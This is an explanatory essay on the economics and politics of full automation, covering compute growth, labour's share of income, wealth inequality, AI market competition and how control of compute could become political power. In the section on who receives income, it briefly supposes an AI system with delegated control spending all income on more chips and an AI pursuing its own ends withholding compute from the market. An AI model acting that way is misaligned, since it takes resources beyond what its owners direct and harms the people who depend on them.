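Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they total 1.5 × 10²² operations per second, or roughly one five-thousandth of the human total. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, compute would match the human total after about 8 years, and the upper limit on the labour share would be one half. After about 12 years, the limit would be 1%.

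The table shows how long this takes with other estimates of the brain's computing power, and if compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, as it did up to mid-2026.

| Operations per second per brain | Limit reaches 50%, compute tripling yearly | Limit reaches 1%, compute tripling yearly | Limit reaches 50%, compute growing 2.6 times yearly | Limit reaches 1%, compute growing 2.6 times yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
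| 10¹⁵ | 6 years | 10 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 8 years | 12 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 10 years | 14 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 12 years | 16 years | 14 years | 19 years |

Making the brain estimate ten times larger delays the dates by only about two years, because compute is growing so quickly. Starting from Epoch's later estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents brings them forward by only about three months, and using the H100's full 8-bit speed of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second brings them forward by seven or eight months.

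These numbers depend on AGI already being able to do every job, so they are not a forecast. They also depend on using the brain's processing speed as the amount of compute needed to replace a worker, which could be wrong by a large factor. They exclude the robots and energy that physical work would require.

Cost is another reason for doubt. For the limit to fall to 50% with the 10¹⁶ estimate, the world would need about 80 billion H100-equivalents. At about $50,000 each, as at New Carlisle, they would cost $4,000 trillion, well over 30 years of current world output. Getting the limit down to 1% would cost about a hundred times more. Compute could keep tripling for that long only if it became far cheaper or the economy became far larger.

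Thompson and colleagues doubt that hardware will keep improving fast enough. Microprocessors became 52% faster each year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% faster each year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics processors such as the H100 have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms might compensate. The commentators cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. In Restrepo's model, better algorithms reduce α, the compute needed to replace each worker. If they cut α to a tenth, the limit on the labour share would arrive about two years sooner without any extra chips.

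The labour share has never fallen nearly as fast as it would in the worked example with 10¹⁶ operations per brain. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% in the United States between 1987 and 2019, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts the usual historical decline at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. In the worked example, the upper limit on the labour share is still 71% after seven years, which is above today's American share and so doesn't force it to fall. The limit then drops to 45% after eight years, 21% after nine and 8% after ten. Past declines are therefore a poor guide to how fast the share would fall if compute could replace everyone.

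### Why building more machines used to raise wages

People have been accumulating machines for centuries without labour's share of income falling to zero. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why using the example of hammers. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As hammers accumulate, each one earns less for its owner, and the labour needed to use them becomes more valuable. Accumulating capital has therefore tended to raise wages.

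Accumulating capital raises labour's share of income only if the return on capital falls fast enough. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a desert where a few people own all the oases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 oases earn $1,000 each. If the owners dig 10 more and water becomes so abundant that each oasis earns only $400, their combined income falls from $10,000 to $8,000. If each oasis still earned $900, their combined income would rise to $18,000. Capital and labour are called gross complements when accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, as in the first case, and gross substitutes when it raises that share.

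Most of the evidence indicates that capital and labour have been complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Among countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. Inventors also mostly look for ways to save labour, as one would expect if labour is the scarce input. The economist Thomas Piketty argued instead in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that accumulating capital tends to increase its share of income. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

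They expect this to change because a robot that can use a hammer does not need a carpenter. Under full automation, an extra machine no longer needs a worker to operate it, so its value need not fall as machines multiply. In Restrepo's equation, the thousandth unit of compute and the trillionth both add the same amount, A, to output, but adding compute no longer makes labour scarcer relative to what the economy needs. Capital and labour become substitutes, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

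*Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages even as it reduced labour's share of income. Wages could still fall in some industries.

### What if some work always needs people?

Restrepo's result depends on compute being able to do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti study an economy in which some tasks may be hard to automate. They call tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits what the economy can produce. How tight this limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume a value of 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

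Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines suddenly did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Suppose machines take over cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP and become infinitely productive at it. The gain in output is still finite, because the economy needs everything else too. Its size depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between that work and the rest of the economy. Output rises by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, rises by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

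Jones and Tonetti find three possible long-run outcomes for capital's share of income. If machines can eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100%, as in Restrepo's model. If 3% of tasks always need people, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because machine work becomes so abundant that it is almost free and nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining 3%. If the share of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share settles near 37%, close to where it is now.

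Someone could therefore control an enormous amount of compute and receive hardly any of the world's income if compute couldn't do a few essential jobs. Present-day data can't rule this out. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes follow nearly the same path for 75 years in all three cases. When they assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, incomes diverge much sooner, and full automation makes income infinite before 2060 in the model.

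The decline in computers' share of income fits the idea of weak links, since businesses have acquired vastly more computing power while paying a smaller share of income for it. But computers could do only a limited range of tasks during that period, and the data come from a 2024 release, before most of the current building boom. The model's estimates of past automation are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call heroic. They mainly estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would be 0.1 points.

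In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains will have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) replies that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow for, and expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, two or three times the rate in their fastest scenario.

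Restrepo rules out permanent weak links by assuming that α is finite for every type of work. Thompson and colleagues consider this assumption too strong. They doubt that compute could replace athletes, since spectators value sport partly for the human struggle. They also show that output can grow without limit as long as compute can do a sufficient subset of tasks, so sport could stay human without holding back the economy.

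Wages in such human work would depend on what people want to buy. If spectators spend a constant fraction of their growing incomes on live sport, athletes keep a constant share of total income however much compute there is, but if spectators spend a fixed sum, that share shrinks towards zero. Thompson and colleagues note that richer consumers have historically shifted their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment, a pattern that Restrepo's assumption of constant returns leaves out. People could keep a substantial share of income if they still wanted human teachers, nurses and performers.

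### How much compute is worth building?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may increase capital's share of income but doubts that it will reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this would require capital either to substitute perfectly for labour, leaving people with no advantage in any task, or to grow faster than labour forever.

Investors will keep adding compute only if it earns enough to cover its cost. Albrecht suggests that savers want a return of 3% to 5% a year and that advanced AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer hardware makes it obsolete. A chip would then have to earn at least 33% of its price each year. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, that is $16,500 a year. The $10,000 a year assumed in the accountant example would justify further building only if the cost fell to about $30,000.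 Once returns drop below the required level, investors stop adding compute, and Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might settle at 60%, 70% or 80%.

This is a good objection to Restrepo's assumption that compute grows without limit, since he doesn't explain who would pay for it. But the labour share could still become very small if compute stopped growing. In the worked example with 10¹⁶ operations per brain, 8 trillion H100-equivalents are enough to limit the labour share to 1%, and it could stay that low permanently without any more compute. Whether the stock of compute levels off before or after reaching that size depends on how cheap compute becomes.

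Perfect substitution is also less drastic than Albrecht suggests when he writes that it would make labour worthless. In Restrepo's model, compute can replace people perfectly in every bottleneck, but workers still earn A × CEU because their work saves compute, which is costly. Their share of income depends on how much compute there is.

Rapid obsolescence reduces what owners can spend. If a chip earns 33% of its price and loses 30% of that price in value, about 90 cents of every dollar it earns goes to replacing it. The whole dollar counts as capital income in the gross labour share, but owners can spend only about 10 cents of it without letting their stock of chips shrink. After replacement costs, income would be divided less unequally than the gross labour share implies.

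### When compute earns a lasting rent

A chip might earn just enough to pay for its replacement and give savers the return they require. If others can't easily add capacity, it might earn more, and this extra income from scarcity is called a rent. Holding compute is much more valuable if these rents last.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that controlling a fixed stock of chips does not guarantee income. If people want only a certain amount of AI output, then as AI becomes more productive, the same chips can supply that amount with fewer other resources. The chips' services become less scarce even though the number of chips stays the same. Competition drives down the price of the output, and payments for compute fall with it. In Song's simulation, each doubling of productivity cuts total compute rent by about two thirds, and the rent eventually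 falls from 64 to less than 0.00001.

Rents persist when demand exceeds what the chips can deliver. If a data centre can serve a million agents at once but customers want two million, they bid up the price until demand falls to one million. Whoever controls the data centre keeps the difference between that price and the running cost. In Song's simulation, with a binding limit of this kind on output, total rent rises from about 446 to 607 as AI becomes more productive.

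These results come from equations with invented numbers, and they need checking. Song used generative AI extensively for the derivations and writing, and according to the preprint, the proofs still need a final manual check. But the basic logic is familiar from economics, and it exposes an important assumption in Restrepo's model, that the economy can always use more compute to produce more output of value. Thompson and colleagues similarly warn that people may eventually have enough of a good.

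If competitors can build more data centres, the price of computing will gradually fall, even if demand is high, until chips earn only the return that savers require. Owners can keep earning more than that only if something limits expansion, such as a shortage of electricity or chip factories, or if a company has enough market power to keep prices above cost.

If the obstacle is something that compute cannot produce, part of the rent may go to whoever owns that resource instead. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals. A mining company that controlled the only deposits could charge more as demand for chips grew, leaving less for the data centre's owner. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of limiting factors such as land and energy, which would weaken the mining company's bargaining power.

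Cheaper AI output can also shift income to owners of assets unrelated to computing. Song finds that when AI output becomes cheaper and people spend less on it overall, they bid up the price of things in fixed supply, such as good locations, which benefits landowners. If people instead buy so much more AI output that their total spending on it rises, the price of those locations falls.

Controlling compute may still matter even if it earns no rent. Song notes that owning compute can bring political influence, access to data and the ability to exclude others, none of which is counted in rental income.

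### Who receives the income

Restrepo writes that most income would go to "owners of computing resources". His equations divide output between people and compute according to what each adds, without specifying who owns the compute. A company, a government or an AI system that held the same chips and rented them out at the market price would therefore receive the same payment.

If humans controlled the New Carlisle campus, its income would go to Amazon's shareholders and creditors, and to Anthropic's investors if Anthropic sold AI services for more than it paid for the chips. If the owners delegated control to an AI system, it might spend all the income on more chips, and the owners could become extremely wealthy on paper while receiving none of the income. A government that held the campus could use the income to pay for public services.

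Restrepo's wage calculation also assumes a competitive market in which compute goes to its most productive use. An AI system pursuing its own ends might keep most of its chips off the market, and people's wages would then depend on the compute still available for hire. The assumption could also fail under human ownership. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the shareholders of AGI companies might gain so much political power that workers would no longer be paid what they add to output.

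## How unequal would ownership become, within and between countries?

If people hold the compute and most income goes to capital, each person's income will depend mainly on what they own. Wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every country and period with records. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of American incomes before redistribution at 0.42 and that of American wealth at 0.75. The wealth figure is somewhat uncertain, since their essay originally gave 0.83, from a UBS report that later disappeared from the web. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

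### What full automation would do to American incomes

Trammell and Patel begin with a simple case in which one fund holds everyone's savings and owns all the world's capital. Everyone earns the same return, so a person with ten times the wealth receives ten times the income from it. As wages shrink to a negligible share of income, the Gini coefficient for income rises to about 0.75, the same as for wealth.

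In practice, people hold different assets, and the poor mostly own things that automation would not make more productive. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City isn't used to make robots, chips or energy, and the very rich of the future would not want to live in it. The land under it is worth little by itself. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. A family that owns its home would still be better off than one that rents, but its share of the nation's income would fall.

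Companies own the capital that would become more productive, and few families own much of a company. The wealthiest 1% of American households hold 54% of the public shares that households own. The next 9% hold 39%, the next 40% hold 6% and the poorer half hold 1%. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would be 0.9. Trammell and Patel think the true figure is well above that, because ownership within the top 1% is probably very unequal too. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares. Ownership of start-ups, which may gain the most, is even more concentrated.

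Wages would reduce this inequality while they lasted. Suppose capital's share of income stopped at 70%, which Albrecht considers possible, and everyone earned the same wage. If capital income were as unequal as wealth is now, the Gini coefficient for all income would be 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53. If it were as unequal as share ownership, the coefficient would be 0.63, equal to the highest income Gini on record for any country, which South Africa reached in 2014. Wages would actually be unequal, so these figures underestimate income inequality at a 70% capital share.

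### Why the gap could keep widening

Inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel doubt that the last two conditions would hold. The rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than the poor, and large investors can get higher returns.

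Differences in saving widen wealth gaps faster when returns are high. Suppose two families each own $1 million and live on what it earns. One saves 90% of its income and the other 50%. At a return of 5% a year, their fortunes grow by 4.5% and 2.5% a year, and the first is twice as large as the second after about 36 years. At a return of 50%, they grow by 45% and 25%, and the first is twice as large in less than five years. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% under full automation. They also expect returns to stay high, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit what extra machines could produce.

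AI advisers would remove some causes of the difference in returns, but the difference would remain. If people let AI systems choose their investments, a mild form of delegated control, individual talent for investing would stop mattering. People who spent the same amount on advice would get equally good advice, but richer families could afford more of it. Families would also continue to choose how much risk to take.

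Investing for the highest average return can shrink a fortune over time. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or lose 60% each year. Its average return is 20% a year, yet someone who puts in everything turns $100 into $80 after one good year and one bad one. Someone who puts in a third of their wealth each year ends up with about $107. One third is the fraction recommended here by the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run.

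Small investors do not have the same opportunities, however. Some new companies grow very quickly by taking customers from older ones, and while they do, their founders, early employees and private backers usually own them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Large investors can send experts to examine the technology, but small investors cannot, and publishing the details would help competitors. The company can therefore get a better price from a large investor.

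Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue. Companies list their shares partly to reach a bigger pool of savings, but if a few people held nearly all wealth, there would be little reason to pay the costs of attracting everyone else. Founding companies has also been a source of new fortunes, but it would no longer be one if AI systems did that work. AI could counter the trend by making intangible assets easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool, but they think it unlikely that the difference in returns would vanish.

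The starting distribution is well documented, but the gap would keep widening only if some families went on saving more than others for generations, and heirs may be less patient than the people who made the fortune. Trammell and Patel think trusts that restrict what heirs can spend would become more common, because a family that spent its fortune could no longer earn another by working.

### A race to save before automation

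The competition for ownership could begin before AI can do everyone's work. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over all labour at an unknown date. The total amount of labour stays the same, but its wages then go to whoever controls the AI workers. Each household's share of those workers depends on how rich it is when they arrive:

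household's share = (its wealth)^λ ÷ sum of (each household's wealth)^λ

The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's wealth affects the number of AI workers it gets. At 0, every household gets the same number, and at 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. Maresca thinks λ could well be above 1, because the richest may have more market power and be better able to use AI.

The table shows how λ affects two hypothetical households, one three times as rich as the other. The last two columns give Maresca's results for the first year, based on forecasts of when such AI will arrive. The forecasts come from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the forecasting platform Metaculus.

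| λ | AI labour for the richer and poorer household | One-year interest rate, Cotra's forecasts | One-year interest rate, Metaculus forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 75% and 25% | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 90% and 10% | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 99% and 1% | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because owning capital brings a claim on future AI workers as well as the ordinary return. People who lend money instead of buying capital give up that claim, so they demand a higher rate. Rates are higher under the Metaculus forecasts because those forecasts give a higher probability to an early arrival.

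Households in the model initially save around 80% of output. Because they all save equally, none ends up with more than the others, and they would have been better off agreeing to save less. Maresca calls this rate extreme and expects real behaviour to be more moderate. The model also exaggerates the urgency of saving, because its households can never buy more AI workers once the AI workers arrive, whereas real households could buy shares or chips later.

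All households in the model start with the same wealth, so the model can't show whether the race would make them less equal. In a country that is already unequal, the race probably would. A family that spends its whole wage on rent and food cannot save 80% of it, and families with debts would pay more interest, partly to families with savings.

### Why poor countries would stop catching up

Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. A poor country has many people who could produce much more with better equipment and methods, which it can import rather than invent. Suppose a workshop's staff make $5,000 of goods each by hand and $20,000 each with imported machines. The owner can raise wages and still make a good profit, so both the country and the investor gain from bringing the machines to the workers.

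A fully automated factory could be built as easily in a poor country as in a rich one, but it would not need the low-wage workers who are poor countries' main attraction to investors. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person. If one country began with $200,000 of capital per person and another with $10,000, both might become ten times as rich, but the first would still be 20 times as rich as the second. Foreign-owned factories in the poorer country would do little to narrow the gap, since their profits would go abroad and they would pay hardly any wages.

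Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could make some countries poorer in absolute terms. A country that sells the products of cheap labour loses income if AI makes them more cheaply elsewhere. Exporters of natural resources can lose income too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manufacturers spend $10 trillion on imported raw materials, or 10% of a world output of $100 trillion. If AI raises world output to $150 trillion but halves the share spent on these materials, the exporters' income falls to $7.5 trillion.

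Losses like these are harder to repair between countries than within one. A government can tax the winners in its own country and pay the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that there is no world government to do this across borders. They also expect information technology to produce a few dominant firms, in a few powerful countries, that sell to everyone else.

They do not expect every developing country to lose. China may be among the winners because its economy has changed so much. They stress that experts disagree greatly about how far AI will change the economy, and they wrote before the current generation of AI systems existed. Their mechanism is still well grounded, because export manufacturing, which relied on plentiful labour, drove East Asia's rapid growth.

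### Which countries have the compute

Ownership of compute is already concentrated in very few countries. At the end of 2025, five American companies held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, and Chinese companies held about 5%. Nearly four fifths of the world's people live outside these two countries.

These figures are based on the owner's nationality, but a company can put its chips in another country. American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states. According to Trammell and Patel, they go there for the region's oil rather than its labour. A country with cheap energy can therefore sell that energy even under full automation.

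The country supplying the power might not get much of the income, though. A campus like New Carlisle, which cost $35 billion, would have to earn about $11.6 billion a year to cover the 33% return in Albrecht's example. If it used its full 1.1 gigawatts all year and paid $50 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $480 million. The country would get roughly 4% of the campus's revenue, plus any tax and rent it charged. It would do better by owning part of the campus, as a Gulf state with large savings can afford to.

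Minerals and other natural resources face a similar limit for now. Trammell and Patel cite research that puts natural resources' share of world income at around 5%, with few signs of an increase. Even if the poorest half of humanity owned all of these resources, that 5% would give each person in that half only a tenth of the world's average income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

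Estimates of the future value of resources differ. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce demand for energy and materials on balance, though they noted that data centres use a lot of power. Trammell and Patel think the resource share could eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, because land would then be the main thing in short supply. In that case, large, sunny countries could become rich if they still owned their land.

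### Could competition pass the gains to everyone?

AI developers might not keep much of the value they create. Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that competition will pass most of it to users through lower prices.

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two can. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive and answering a request is cheap, so two firms that train similar models each pay the large cost of training. More users may also provide more data, which improves the model and attracts more users.

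Goldstein and Salib reply that a rival does not have to match the leader's spending. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million to reproduce two years later. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

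They also think user data has become much less important. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. This depends more on good problems than on many users. Prices have also fallen quickly. According to Goldstein and Salib, the price of OpenAI's leading model dropped from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens between January and August 2025.

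Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what developers can charge. Goldstein and Salib put them about six months behind the best closed models, but their source is a magazine article from November 2024, so the figure describes an earlier generation of models. If the lag is still that short, a developer can charge a high price only for what its newest model can do, and only for a few months.

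A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for research however many users it has, and OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025. This weakens the argument that the fixed cost is small, which rests on comparing a training cost of about $1 billion with perhaps $5 billion for answering users' requests and over $13 billion in revenue. Cheap imitation better explains how a firm can stay six months behind than how a new firm could lead.

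### Who receives the savings

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible world in 2045 in which output has grown by 10% a year to $672 trillion. Four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue, but competition has cut their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. Together they would earn about 0.06% of world output. Investors in AI would have done poorly while society did very well, so wealth might be less unequal than today.

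In this scenario the companies charge just enough to cover their energy and computing, so most of the remaining 99% of their revenue, almost $40 trillion, would go to the owners of data centres and their suppliers. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave those markets out of their analysis. They acknowledge that the markets for chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated than the market for AI models, and that a company in one of them could capture the gains. They take no position on whether this concentration will last, since AMD, Intel and Google are all trying to take business from Nvidia.

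Open models can also shift income from the companies that train models to the companies that own compute, because someone who downloads a free model still needs chips to run it. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of new technologies have usually kept only a small part of the profits, and that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold goods that trains could carry cheaply. AI users could gain in the same way if compute also became cheap.

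Even perfect competition among data centres would not make ownership more equal, because the owners would still earn the return that savers require. Trammell and Patel's argument therefore does not depend on monopoly.

Lower prices would raise everyone's living standards without necessarily changing their relative positions. If all prices fell by 90%, someone with $10,000 and someone with $10 million could each buy ten times as much as before, but the second person would still be 1,000 times richer. Some differences in welfare might still shrink, for example if a nurse and a billionaire used the same free medical adviser and got equally good advice.

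### Pension funds and wider ownership

A pension fund can reduce the advantage of large investors because it pools many people's savings, hires experts and can buy into private companies. If such funds held half of all shares and everyone had an equal stake in them, while the other half stayed distributed as public shares are now, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would fall from 0.9 to 0.45.

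Existing pension funds do not give everyone an equal stake. People usually build up a pension from their wages, so those with low pay or no job get little, and most funds have no members in poor countries. Automation would also cut off contributions. Today the young save part of their wages and own capital by the time they retire. Trammell and Patel expect that when wages are a tiny part of income, this will no longer work and what young people own will depend on what their parents gave them. Pension funds could protect people who had already saved for decades, but their grandchildren might be unable to join.

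### Evidence that would favour each view

Settling the disagreement requires knowing the profit margins of chip and data-centre owners as well as those of AI developers. If developers' margins on AI models fell towards 1% while chip and data-centre owners kept high margins, competition would have moved the income to those owners. Goldstein and Salib's scenario would look much more likely if both sets of margins fell and open models stayed only months behind the leading models.

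If capital's share of income kept rising as machines accumulated, that would support Trammell and Patel's prediction, because accumulation has tended to lower that share in the past. Their account of who gets rich would gain support if private firms' share of corporate capital rose further from 19% and the gap between large and small investors' returns widened. A broad rise in the poorer half of households' share of household-owned stock, now 1%, would be evidence against that account.

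Evidence for Maresca's race would be interest rates rising well above the return on ordinary capital, while people save more, before AI has replaced most workers. High interest rates alone would be weak evidence, since expecting faster growth raises long-term rates even in the model without a race. If the poorest countries keep growing faster than the richest as automation spreads, and do so without oil, minerals or large investments abroad, labour is probably still worth more than the argument for full automation assumes.

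## How could control of compute become political power?

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars, carry out orders and run the economy. People could ask for something in return, because a government that lost their cooperation risked losing its revenue, its army or control of the country. If AI systems did this work instead, governments would depend less on ordinary people and more on whoever controlled the compute those systems ran on.

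### What rulers have needed people for

A government funded by taxes benefits when its people are productive, so it has a reason to pay for schools. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) trace much of modern government to needs like this. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Governments that needed motivated soldiers from the general population had a reason to extend political rights. Even the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan invested in public education and the rule of law, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later.

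Workers also gained from the threat of revolt. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how the industrial revolution destroyed traditional ways of life and brought a threat of socialist revolution. Advanced economies responded by building welfare states, with pensions, unemployment insurance, and public education and healthcare.

Officials and soldiers can protect people by refusing orders. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include relatives, and an army can stand aside while others overthrow a government that has antagonised it. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police.

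In the past, new weapons have changed whom rulers need. Carvalho gives the example of the samurai. They were among the most skilled swordsmen in the world, but they were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and soon lost their position in Japanese society. Rifles led rulers to rely on ordinary conscripts instead of a small warrior class, and autonomous weapons could make the conscripts dispensable too.

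*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution gave people the vote because offering money would not have been enough to prevent it. A payment made during unrest does not guarantee another after the unrest ends. The vote changes who makes later decisions, so it commits the elite to future redistribution.

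Suppose, with invented numbers, that citizens can organise a revolt in only one year out of five, and that a successful revolt would be worth $3,000 to each of them. The elite promises everyone $1,000 a year. Citizens expect to receive $1,000 this year and nothing in the four years when they pose no threat, so they revolt. If they have the vote, they can secure $1,000 every year, or $5,000 over five years, so they have no reason to revolt.

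An elite with an automated army might never fear revolt, and so would have no reason to offer either money or votes. The theory explains less about countries where people already vote. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in later work that democracy lasts when elites have no strong incentive to overthrow it. Automation could strengthen that incentive by making repression easier, since automated soldiers cannot refuse orders, and by giving the elite more income for voters to tax.

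However, the elite could afford to be generous. In the invented country of 100 people, doubling everyone else's income would cost the owner of the data centre $9.9 million out of $40.1 million. A coup to avoid that bill would be worthwhile only if it were cheap and safe.

### What happened in countries with oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, which requires little work from citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and that the government can use its resource income to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. A government that got most of its income from compute might behave the same way.

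Researchers disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democratic. But comparing countries can mislead, because an oil producer may differ from its neighbours in other lasting ways. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) therefore compares each country with its own past, and finds no association between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. The 2011 version warns that unobserved differences between countries may have produced the results of earlier studies.

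Andersen and Ross reply that Haber and Menaldo, whose data run from 1800 to 2006, may be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies used to take much of developing countries' oil income. During the 1970s, governments gained the power to capture it themselves.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of compute on democracy would depend on whether the government receives the income from it. American companies own most AI compute, so in most countries they would resemble the foreign oil companies of the 1950s. A government that received only a small electricity payment from a foreign-owned data center would still need ordinary taxpayers, but it would need them much less if it owned the chips or taxed their owners heavily. This would be true even if it introduced the tax to support people who had lost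 their jobs.

*Crude Democracy*, a book on resource-rich countries, argues that oil can promote democracy as well as authoritarianism, through different mechanisms. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that oil could promote democracy by paying for public services, which would give voters less reason to tax the rich and the rich less reason to fear voters. Publicly owned compute might reassure the rich in the same way, but privately owned compute would not, because its owners would be the rich people voters wanted to tax.

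The comparison with oil is imperfect in two ways. Governments in oil-rich countries still need people as soldiers and officials, so automation could make a government far less dependent on its citizens than oil has. However, Andersen and Ross's evidence is about authoritarian countries that fail to become democratic, so it is a weaker guide to whether an established democracy would collapse.

### How people could lose influence without a seizure of power

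Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence that happens because institutions stop needing people. Institutions replace people because machines do the work better or more cheaply, and those that refuse lose out to competitors that automate. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this process requires neither a sudden jump in AI capabilities nor a plot by AI systems.

A government has reason to automate because rival countries may gain an advantage if it does not, and because AI administrators can work without rest and do not take bribes or build power bases of their own. The public might like the results, which could include less crime and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. If AI systems also ran surveillance and policing, the government could stop a protest before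 it put pressure on anyone.

In the country of 100 people, automation makes the owner of the data centre the main source of government revenue. Before automation, a 20% income tax raised $1 million, or $10,000 from each person. Afterwards the same tax raises $10 million, of which the owner pays $8 million and the other 99 people pay $2 million, mostly out of payments that the owner funds. A tax strike by the 99 would cost the government at most a fifth of its revenue, while the owner could threaten nearly all of it.

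People influence the economy through what they buy and which jobs they will do. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so most companies have to sell things that people want. If wages became a tiny part of income and AI systems made more of the purchases, companies would do better by serving customers other than people. People could then lose their share of economic influence even if their purchasing power stayed the same or grew, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

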